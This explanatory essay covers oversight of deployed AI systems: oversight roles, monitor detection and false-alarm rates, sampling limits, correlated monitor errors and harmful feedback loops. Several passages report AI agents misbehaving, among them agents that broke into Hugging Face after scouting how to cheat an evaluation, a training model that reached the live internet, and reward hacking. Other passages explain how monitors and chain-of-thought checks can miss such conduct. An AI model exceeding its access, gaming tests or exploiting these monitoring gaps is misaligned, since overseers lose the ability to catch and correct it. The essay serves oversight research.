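# Oversight of deployed AI systems: why monitoring often falls short and what an adequate regime would need

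## What oversight of a deployed AI system consists of

Oversight of an AI system means watching what it does once it is in use and having the power to correct, limit or stop it. Much of the research on oversight comes from cockpits, nuclear plants and factories, where people have supervised machines for decades. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act now requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The systems people oversee fall into two broad groups. Decision systems score or sort cases for someone such as a doctor or a benefits official. Agents carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or code.

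Oversight includes both monitoring a system's outputs and intervening to change the outcome. For example, a program gives a benefits claim a risk score of 87 out of 100 for overpayment. A caseworker checks the score against the file, sees that the suspicious income is a late payment from a former employer, and clears the claim. Checking the score was monitoring, and clearing the claim was intervention. If office rules had required her to refer every claim above 80 to the fraud team, she would have spotted the same error, but the claimant would still have gone without the money.

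Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project and goes to lunch. The agent runs two hundred commands, one of which deletes a folder containing the only copy of some data. The log records every command, but nobody reads it until she comes back, and by then she can only stop the agent from deleting more. Unlike the caseworker under the strict rule, who had monitoring but could not intervene, the programmer had a working stop button, but nobody was monitoring the agent when stopping it could have saved the data.

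### Who can oversee, and when

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count a wide range of acts as intervention, from correcting one output or halting a process to retraining or redesigning the system. Hardly anyone is in a position to do all of them. Roughly, the powers divide like this:

| Who | What they can usually see | What they can usually stop or change |
|---|---|---|
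| User | Their own task, its outputs, any requests for approval | That task |
| Assigned overseer | The cases or alerts that reach them, with the file behind each | Single outputs; the whole system only if the deployer grants that authority |
| Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Results across many cases, complaints, its own logs | Its own use of the system |
| Developer (the organisation that built it) | The model's internals, plus whatever usage data contracts and privacy rules allow | The model, its safeguards and access to it |
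| Independent assessor | What the developer or deployer shows them | Usually nothing directly; they can report or refuse approval |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | What the law lets it order |

In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, several people respond to the same fault in an AI tool that flags bleeding on head scans. A radiologist notices a wrong result and changes that patient's report. A clinical safety officer sees that such errors are becoming more common, and a hospital committee then limits the tool to certain patient groups. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues call the radiologist's part real-time oversight and the work on patterns over days or weeks systemic oversight. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce regulations and contracts. Some failures are visible only across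 many cases, so a caseworker who sees thirty claims a week has little chance of noticing that the score treats one group of claimants worse than another.

People given a role in oversight may also have no power to change how a system is used. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), includes the case of Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not alter how the algorithm was applied.

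Timing matters as much as rank. In Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes between approving an output (a "human in the loop"), monitoring a process with the option to step in ("on the loop"), and examining an output after someone has contested it. A check may cover every output or only a sample. Approval in advance can prevent harm, but it requires attention at every step. Review afterwards takes less attention and can still get the caseworker's claimant her money back, but it comes too late to save the deleted folder.

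As users of coding agents gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, requires users to approve each action by default, though they can turn this off. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which draws on Anthropic's figures, users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approve all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share passes 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they don't seem to be simply giving up oversight. Resilient Cyber also reports that users approve 93% of permission requests, but this rate could come from careful people checking an agent that is nearly always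 right or from people who click without looking.

Checking every output is unpleasant even where it is possible. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave domain experts 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded test answers, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Many participants went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were design workshops with four groups of three people, so they provide better evidence of how the work feels than of how many errors people catch.

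Developers partly decide how often an agent has to stop and ask. The central claim of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability.

### Four conditions for a person to be effective

Putting a person in one of these positions does not by itself make oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person can do this reliably if and only if four conditions are met. There must be an action that would avert the risk, and the person must know that the risk exists and which action would help, be able to carry that action through, and want to do so.

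*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A subtler example comes from Polish job centres, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS recounts that they had excessive workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

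*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect. The caseworker needs to see the file, for example, but not to know the formula behind the score.

Sterz and colleagues use *self-control* to mean that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Their example is someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

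*Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role, chiefly to reduce risk while giving other interests due weight. The EDPS cites Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income and issued debt notices. Staff understood enough to override the notices and in theory could have done so, but management targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy. Performance targets can therefore undermine fitting intentions even when staff mean no harm.

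Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so their account of oversight amounts to "moral responsibility plus fitting intentions". An organisation that withholds power or information from its overseers therefore cannot fairly blame them for what they fail to stop. People in that position seem to feel less responsible, too. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. This finding concerns perceived responsibility and does not show whether they oversaw any worse.

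The account's weakness is the word "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a university admissions tool require different amounts of power and knowledge. They set aside the question of how much is enough. The conditions are therefore good for identifying oversight that exists in name only, but much less useful for certifying that oversight is adequate.

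### Monitoring as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues tie the knowledge condition to monitoring and the power condition to intervention, and treat monitoring as a signal detection task. The overseer looks for evidence that something is wrong (cues) and accumulates it until it justifies intervening. Monitoring can fail in three ways. The cue may be unavailable, for instance because the log containing it is in another department. The overseer may miss it on a crowded screen. Or the overseer may notice it but misread it, as when a radiologist mistakes a wrong flag for a subtle bleed. These failures need different fixes, since better training, for example, does not help when the system never displays the cue.

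Signal detection also supplies the two basic measures of a monitor, human or automated. The *detection rate* is the share of real failures examined that it flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases examined that it flags. A monitor that examines 100 bad actions and 1,000 harmless ones, and flags 90 of the first and 50 of the second, has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Neither number means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything detects every failure. For this reason OpenAI researchers in *Monitoring Monitorability* score monitors by a product:

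score = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The monitor above scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. The formula gives both rates equal weight, which may not suit a hospital, where a missed bleed does far more harm than a second look.

Both rates concern only what the monitor examines. *Coverage* is the share of a system's activity that any monitor examines, so a coverage figure depends on which activity is counted in the total. IT Brief UK reported that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents was outside monitoring, but that figure applies only to coding traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company's misalignment monitors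 were not running.

*Response time* is the time between a failure and an effective intervention. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a model in training that reached the live internet in September through a misconfigured network service. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The full response time was longer, because those 18 minutes only cover the period before the review began.

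Oversight can also decay through automation bias and drift. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking, as when the caseworker accepts the day's fortieth high score without opening the file. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely with reliable systems, where it is rational to pay attention to other things. *Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes a system less reliable. A fraud score built on claimants with one steady employer will become less accurate as more claimants work on short contracts, even if nobody changes the program.

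The first check on an agent's activity is often done by another program. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a process that starts with automated checks that take little compute and ends with human responders. The check that takes the least compute is the *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals while it runs. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a company's own research, describes probes that detect the internal signal accompanying reward hacking, which is earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result, and also passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear. That sample is worth checking because the detection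 rate can't be estimated from flagged cases alone.

A monitor may also read the *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. An agent might write there that it will delete a failing test so that the rest pass, and a monitor could catch the plan before the deletion. A model's *monitorability* is how reliably this works, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that it depends on both the monitor and the agent. Monitorability may decline, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from proxies that the company calls imperfect, that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor this way.

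### Why testing before release cannot replace monitoring

Testing a system thoroughly before deployment is not enough, partly because designers have to make assumptions about the conditions of use, and those assumptions do not always hold. The EDPS cites the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. With agents, users also change the conditions. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model can handle, based on how long the task would take a human. Anthropic contrasts this estimate with its own records. The estimate does not measure how long people let an agent run or when they interrupt it, and Anthropic's view is that neither kind of measurement gives a complete picture alone.

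Tests of any practical size can also miss rare failures by chance, since many AI systems can give different outputs to the same input. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 independent runs has about a 90% chance of showing no failures (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). A million uses after release would produce about a hundred failures.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, a clean result is weak evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use. Goodfire describes the agents in the Hugging Face attack as doing reconnaissance on how to get away with cheating on an evaluation, so they almost certainly treated their task as an evaluation. This shows that the agents recognised a test, but not that they faked good behaviour for it, which would be harder to catch.

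None of this justifies inadequate testing. The EDPS warns that organisations may test too little because they assume a human will catch any remaining problems.

The evidence on how often humans and monitors catch problems is very uneven. Theory can show that an arrangement is bound to fail, but not how many real ones do. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, such as a wrong recommendation on the screen, though participants usually know they are being studied. Developers' operating records cover enormous volumes of real activity, but the developers do the counting. Field studies, surveys and a report on monitoring from NIST, the US standards agency, cover what people in ordinary workplaces do or say they do, and seldom what they missed. Incident investigations explain a single failure in depth without giving a rate. Legal texts specify who must do what but don't show whether anyone does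 it. Other industries have decades of experience with outside auditors, including auditors who depend on the companies they check. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on how closely AI resembles those industries.

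## What a monitor can miss even when it works

A monitor can work exactly as designed while most failures still go uncorrected. This is largely because failures are rare, several steps have to succeed before anyone stops one, and the true outcome of a case may be unknown.

### Rare failures and false alarms

In an example with invented figures, a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor checks every session, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones each day, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged sessions is harmful. At five minutes per flag, human review takes about 84 hours a day, full-time work for more than ten people.

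By the product score in the previous section, this is an excellent monitor (0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 0.90). That score ignores the *base rate*, the share of cases that are actually failures. Bayes' theorem brings it in:

share of flags that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Someone who concludes from "90% detection" that a flag is 90% likely to be real commits the base-rate fallacy.

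*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the formula to software that looks for intrusions on computer networks. Axelsson assumed a small network with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting about ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms, even with enough time to check them all.

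Whether a monitor counts as good enough therefore depends heavily on the assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that misses 25% of the bad cases can meet the second condition with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.8%. At the imaginary company, where 10 sessions in a million are harmful, it would need a rate of at most about 3 in a million. *PreAct-Bench* describes its 8% as a proxy, based on how often users make malicious requests rather than how often models misbehave.

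Statistics about the sessions that a monitor clears can also be misleading. At the imaginary company, about 99.9999% of cleared sessions are harmless. The figure would be nearly as high for a monitor that never flagged anything, because 99.999% of all sessions are harmless.

A second stage of screening can make the reviews manageable. Suppose a slower, more careful program rechecks the flagged sessions and passes on 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. People then receive about 8 harmful sessions and 50 harmless ones a day, and their work falls from 84 hours to under 5. However, the two stages together miss 1.9 harmful sessions a day on average, almost twice as many as the first stage alone.

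Companies can leave this loss out of their reports. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts written to contain harmful actions), but not how often those transcripts get past the later filters and reach a person. The filters matter because Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

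### Losses between a failure and a fix

Stopping a failure takes several steps, and each step loses some cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that monitors examine 90% of failures and flag 80% of those, that 90% of the alerts reach a person, and that the person acts in time on 70% of the alerts received.

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.45

Out of 1,000 failures, the monitors examine 900 and flag 720. A person learns of 648 and stops about 454. More than half of the failures get through, even though no single step loses more than 30% of the cases that reach it.

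A perfect detection rate would raise the total to 57%. If people acted in time in 90% of cases instead of 70%, the total would rise to 58%, so this company would do slightly better to hire reviewers than to perfect its monitor.

The multiplication is exact only if each figure describes the failures that remained after the previous step. Companies may not have such figures. Coverage, for example, is the share of activity that is monitored, and failures may cluster in the rest. The agents that broke into Hugging Face started out in unmonitored activity. If half of all failures occurred in the unmonitored 10%, the first figure would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and the total to 25%.

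The steps also affect each other, because false alarms take up the time of the people who have to act on real ones. Pistillo and colleagues divide response time into three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. The first two delays were short for the OpenAI model that reached the internet during training, but Pistillo and colleagues report that the run continued for another two and a half hours. They also consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week. They concede that staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, but a response time measured in a quiet week is still a poor guide to how long the response would take during a large incident.

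For these reasons they propose testing the whole chain at once. The company would plant flaws throughout its agents' activity, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. The US Transportation Security Administration does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images. The company's results would probably overstate how well its oversight works, since people and models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted flaws also cannot show how often an AI system would misbehave unprompted, a limit that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for tests in which researchers instruct the system to misbehave.

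### What a random sample can find

Reviewers can also read sessions chosen at random. Unlike reading only what a monitor flags, this doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a failure looks like. *Hodoscope* (2026) argues that nobody can assume language-model judges will catch kinds of misbehaviour they have not been primed to recognise. Its tool looks for behaviour that is unusually common in one group of agents compared with others, and directs people to it.

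The disadvantage of a random sample is that it can easily miss something rare. If reviewers read 0.2% of transcripts, they will examine a failure that appears in only one transcript once in 500 times. If a failure leaves traces in 100 transcripts, the chance that they read at least one of them is:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The failure would have to appear in about 1,500 transcripts to have a 95% chance of being caught. Even then, a reader would have to be able to recognise it from a single transcript. An agent that leaked a password one character per session might leave a hundred transcripts that each look harmless.

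At the imaginary company, a 0.2% sample is 2,000 sessions a day. Reviewers spend 167 hours a day reading them and find one harmful session every 50 days on average. When they spend 84 hours a day on the monitor's flags instead, they find nine a day.

The reviewers could do better by concentrating on risky sessions. Suppose 1% of sessions involve permission to delete data, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If the reviewers used all 2,000 reviews on this group, they would find 1.6 harmful sessions a day on average, but the company would learn nothing about the other 990,000 sessions.

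Random samples are more useful for estimating how common failures are, including the ones that monitors miss. Even a sample with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

This bound is often weaker than people might expect. After 3,000 clean transcripts, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 harmful sessions a day at the imaginary company. To rule out a rate above 10 in a million, reviewers would have to spend 25,000 hours reading 300,000 transcripts without finding a failure. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognised only 60%, the bound would rise to 5/n.

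### When the right answer comes late or never

With many decision systems, even a careful reviewer can't yet tell whether a decision was wrong. Machine-learning researchers call the true outcome of a case its *label*. For a loan, that is whether the borrower repaid. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list the lack of reliable labels among the barriers to checking that a system still works.

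Some labels arrive too late. If a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and takes a year to find out who defaults, it will make about 12,000 loans using a score that stopped working in January before the first full results come in. The lender could use an earlier sign instead, such as a missed payment in the first three months. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the same approach in medicine, where readmission to hospital within 30 days can stand in for an outcome at 90 days. These *surrogate labels* arrive sooner but only work while the early sign still predicts the later outcome. For example, a treatment that only delayed complications until day 40 would look successful if judged by 30-day readmissions.

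Other labels never arrive. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them default. The lender never learns whether the 400 applicants it refused would have repaid. It turned away 380 good customers if 20 of them would have defaulted, but only 200 if 200 would have. Its records would be the same either way, and more records of the same kind would not settle the question. Fraud scores have a similar problem if officials investigate only the high scores. The lending and fraud systems both affect the data that people later use to judge them.

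Labels can be missing for agents' work too, because a bug in code an agent wrote may surface months after someone approved it. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track random samples of AI-generated work and record whether each defect comes to light during review, after review, or once the work is in use. This would give an estimate of what reviewers miss, although Chan and colleagues note that later checks may not catch every defect either.

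Without labels, a monitor can still detect some forms of drift. The hardest form to detect is *concept drift*, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

| What changes | Example with a credit score | What a monitor can see without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | More applicants have short-term contracts | The change in applications, but not whether the score has become less accurate |
| Inputs and their relationship to outcomes | A factory closes, so incomes fall and borrowers with any given income default more often | The fall in incomes, but not the higher risk at each income |
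| Only the relationship | Rents rise, so the same kinds of applicants default more often | Nothing |

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) lists four warning signs that need no labels: a shift in the inputs, a shift in the scores, rising uncertainty, and growing disagreement between models. It also explains why none of them can reveal concept drift on its own. A monitor without labels can only calculate things from the inputs. If the mix of inputs stays the same, the mix of results from any such calculation, however sophisticated, also stays the same, whatever happens to the borrowers afterwards.

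*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that no one can predict a model's decline with certainty without labels, but adds that some kinds of shift become detectable under added assumptions, for instance about what causes what. In practice, according to *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024), people usually test for changes in the inputs and predictions as a proxy for concept drift. This proxy can miss drift, and it can also produce false alarms. For example, a lender that opens a branch in a new town will see different applicants even if its score works well there.

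### Two monitors with the same blind spots

Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of failures. If their errors are independent, meaning the second is no more likely to miss a failure that the first one missed than any other, together they miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If the second misses half of the failures that the first one missed, together they miss 5%. If both miss exactly the same failures, together they still miss 10%, and the second monitor detects nothing new.

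Shared errors also weaken the imaginary company's second stage of screening, which cut 1,000 false alarms to 50. The second program may flag the same harmless sessions as the first. If it sent 40% of the false alarms to human reviewers instead of 5%, the reviewers would still have about 34 hours of work a day.

There is good evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar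 as models become more capable, and warns that people may rely more on AI oversight just as its failures become more correlated.

The 60% figure can't simply replace the 1% in the calculation above. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and a monitor that can only flag or clear a case has just one possible wrong answer. The relevant figure for monitoring is how often both are wrong on the same case. Kim and colleagues do show how shared mistakes can spoil a check. When they used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

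Using a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Putting one kind of judge behind the other gained little. The study covered grading and only two decision models, so it is weak evidence about monitors that look for misbehaving agents.

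People and monitors can also miss the same things. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI observes that this means little if the employees catch only obvious cases.

A company can measure how often two monitors miss the same failures by giving both the same planted failures and counting how many neither catches. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 planted failures with no joint misses to claim, with 95% confidence, that the joint miss rate is below 1%.

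The real values of these quantities have to be measured. Axelsson described his own probabilities as subjective and called for measurements to replace them. A company can estimate its monitor's detection rate by planting failures, but only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. The base rate is harder to measure because, as Chan and colleagues note, AI systems may try to evade detection, so the number of incidents a company observes could be far below the true number. A company with no recorded incidents therefore can't tell from the record alone whether its system is safe or its monitor is poor.

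## Feedback loops that ordinary monitoring does not show

A prediction can become more accurate because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky. The higher payments make those customers more likely to default, and the defaults seem to confirm the prediction. In a feedback loop like this, the system's outputs alter the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. Ordinary monitoring compares predictions with outcomes, so it can't show that the predictions helped to cause the outcomes.

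### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a bank's borrowers default before it makes any predictions. Once it starts, each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to the default rate:

default rate = 10 + ½ × predicted rate

The bank trains its first model on the old records, so the model predicts that 10% of borrowers will default. At the new, higher interest rates, 15% default. The bank retrains the model on these outcomes, the model then predicts 15%, and the bank raises its interest rates again.

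| Round | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% | 1.25 points |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The error halves each round and approaches zero, while the default rate approaches twice its original level. Anyone tracking only the error would see steady improvement. They would probably also attribute the first 5-point gap to drift, which is routinely fixed by retraining, but here each retraining raises the default rate further.

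At 20%, the model is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would have a smaller expected error on the data this one produces. In symbols, a model with parameters θ* is stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

where ℓ is the loss (the measure of error) and D(θ*) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model θ*. Retraining a stable model just gives the same model back.

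Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ is the least the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. For the bank, ε is ½, and with squared error γ and β are both 2, so the condition holds (½ < 1). If each point of predicted risk added 1.5 points to the default rate, the condition would fail. Predictions would rise from 10 to 25 to 47.5, and the error would grow from 15 points to 22.5. Tracking the error would reveal this stronger loop, but not the bank's weaker one.

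The theorem concerns the model's accuracy and does not guarantee good outcomes for borrowers. In the example, 20% is the most accurate prediction the bank could make, even taking the loop into account. Stable models are not always accurate either, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest loss of any model. In its constructed example, this happens once ε exceeds half the limit of γ ÷ β, so retraining reliably leads to the worst model when ε is between half the limit and the limit. However, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the model has only a weak effect on the data.

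Many real systems fall outside the theorem because it requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere (strong convexity), which neural networks generally lack. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee disappears if any assumption fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can still converge without strong convexity, under slightly different assumptions about how the data respond to the model. But a bank usually doesn't know how its data respond. When Perdomo and colleagues ran simulations on a real credit dataset, they had to assume how applicants would react to the score.

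### Police patrols and crime records

A loop can also arise from where people look. Police departments use crime records to decide where to patrol, and patrols produce new records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this as an urn of coloured balls, with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B:

1. The urn starts with some red balls for crimes recorded in A and some black balls for crimes recorded in B.
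2. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

The model assumes, favourably to the police, that the officer finds crime at each neighbourhood's true rate. The only flaw in the data is that they omit crime in neighbourhoods where the officer is not present.

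If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the department never finds this out. Ensign and colleagues prove that the split of patrols settles at a random level, influenced by the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to A.

Now suppose that a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B an 11% chance. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each area's share of crime, which would give B 52.4% of them, but they prove that B eventually gets them all. When patrols are split evenly, B produces 52.4% of new records on average, and when it gets 52.4% of patrols, it produces 54.8%. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of patrols, so the split keeps moving towards B.

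The proof doesn't say how long the process takes, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. By a rough calculation, an urn that started with one ball of each colour would need about 100 billion recorded crimes in B before B got ten times as many patrols as A. The loop should move faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use and letting old records gradually expire. The busier area's correct share of patrols was 56.7%, but over 1,000 simulated days its share converged on 100%. A department that judged its program by the percentage of discovered crimes that were in the area it had chosen would then get a score of 100%.

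Calls from residents weaken the loop because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols if the department weights reports and discoveries equally and both reflect the true rates. This is close to the correct 52.4%, so the extreme result depends heavily on all the records coming from patrols.

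One proposed correction is to discard crime records in proportion to patrols. If an officer patrols area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, the department discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. If the crime rates are equal, both areas then add records equally fast (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right ratio of crime between the areas.

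With a 90/10 split, the correction discards 82% of the records. It also can't recover anything about a neighbourhood that gets no patrols. Ensign and colleagues concede that the correction may fail if discovered and reported crime do not track true crime, for example because residents of one area call the police less often.

### Medical predictions that come true

A gloomy medical prediction can come true because it leads doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can harm patients while its measured performance improves. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare end-stage cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy and decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing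 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the result might look like this:

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at 6 months | Fast-growing: alive at 6 months | Total alive | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

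The AUC, a standard measure of performance, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises even though twenty more patients have died, because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups.

The proof covers a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies across ordinary ranges of treatment effects, sometimes with AUC gains of more than 0.1. Neither result shows how many hospital models cause this kind of harm.

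A useful model can also appear to be failing. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients whom a model rates at high risk of heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of those patients have heart attacks and the model's AUC can fall. A hospital that tracked only AUC might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

Another common check is for *calibration*, meaning that, for example, half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival actually survive. This check would flag the model in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that stays calibrated after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, so a useful model should lose calibration as well. If the hospital responded by retraining, the new model would predict 30% survival,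 the same patients would go untreated, and the model would be perfectly calibrated. As at the bank, retraining would remove the warning sign while the harm continued.

### People who absorb a system's bias

A system can also change the judgement of the people who check it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified arrays as "more sad" 65% of the time.

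Another 50 people then judged new arrays, saw the network's answer after each one, and could change their own. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, and this rose to 56.3% while they worked with it and 61.4% in the last block. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer for that array, so they had become more biased themselves and were not just copying.

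The network exaggerated the bias because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If the pictures don't help to predict the answer, always choosing the more common answer gives the fewest errors.

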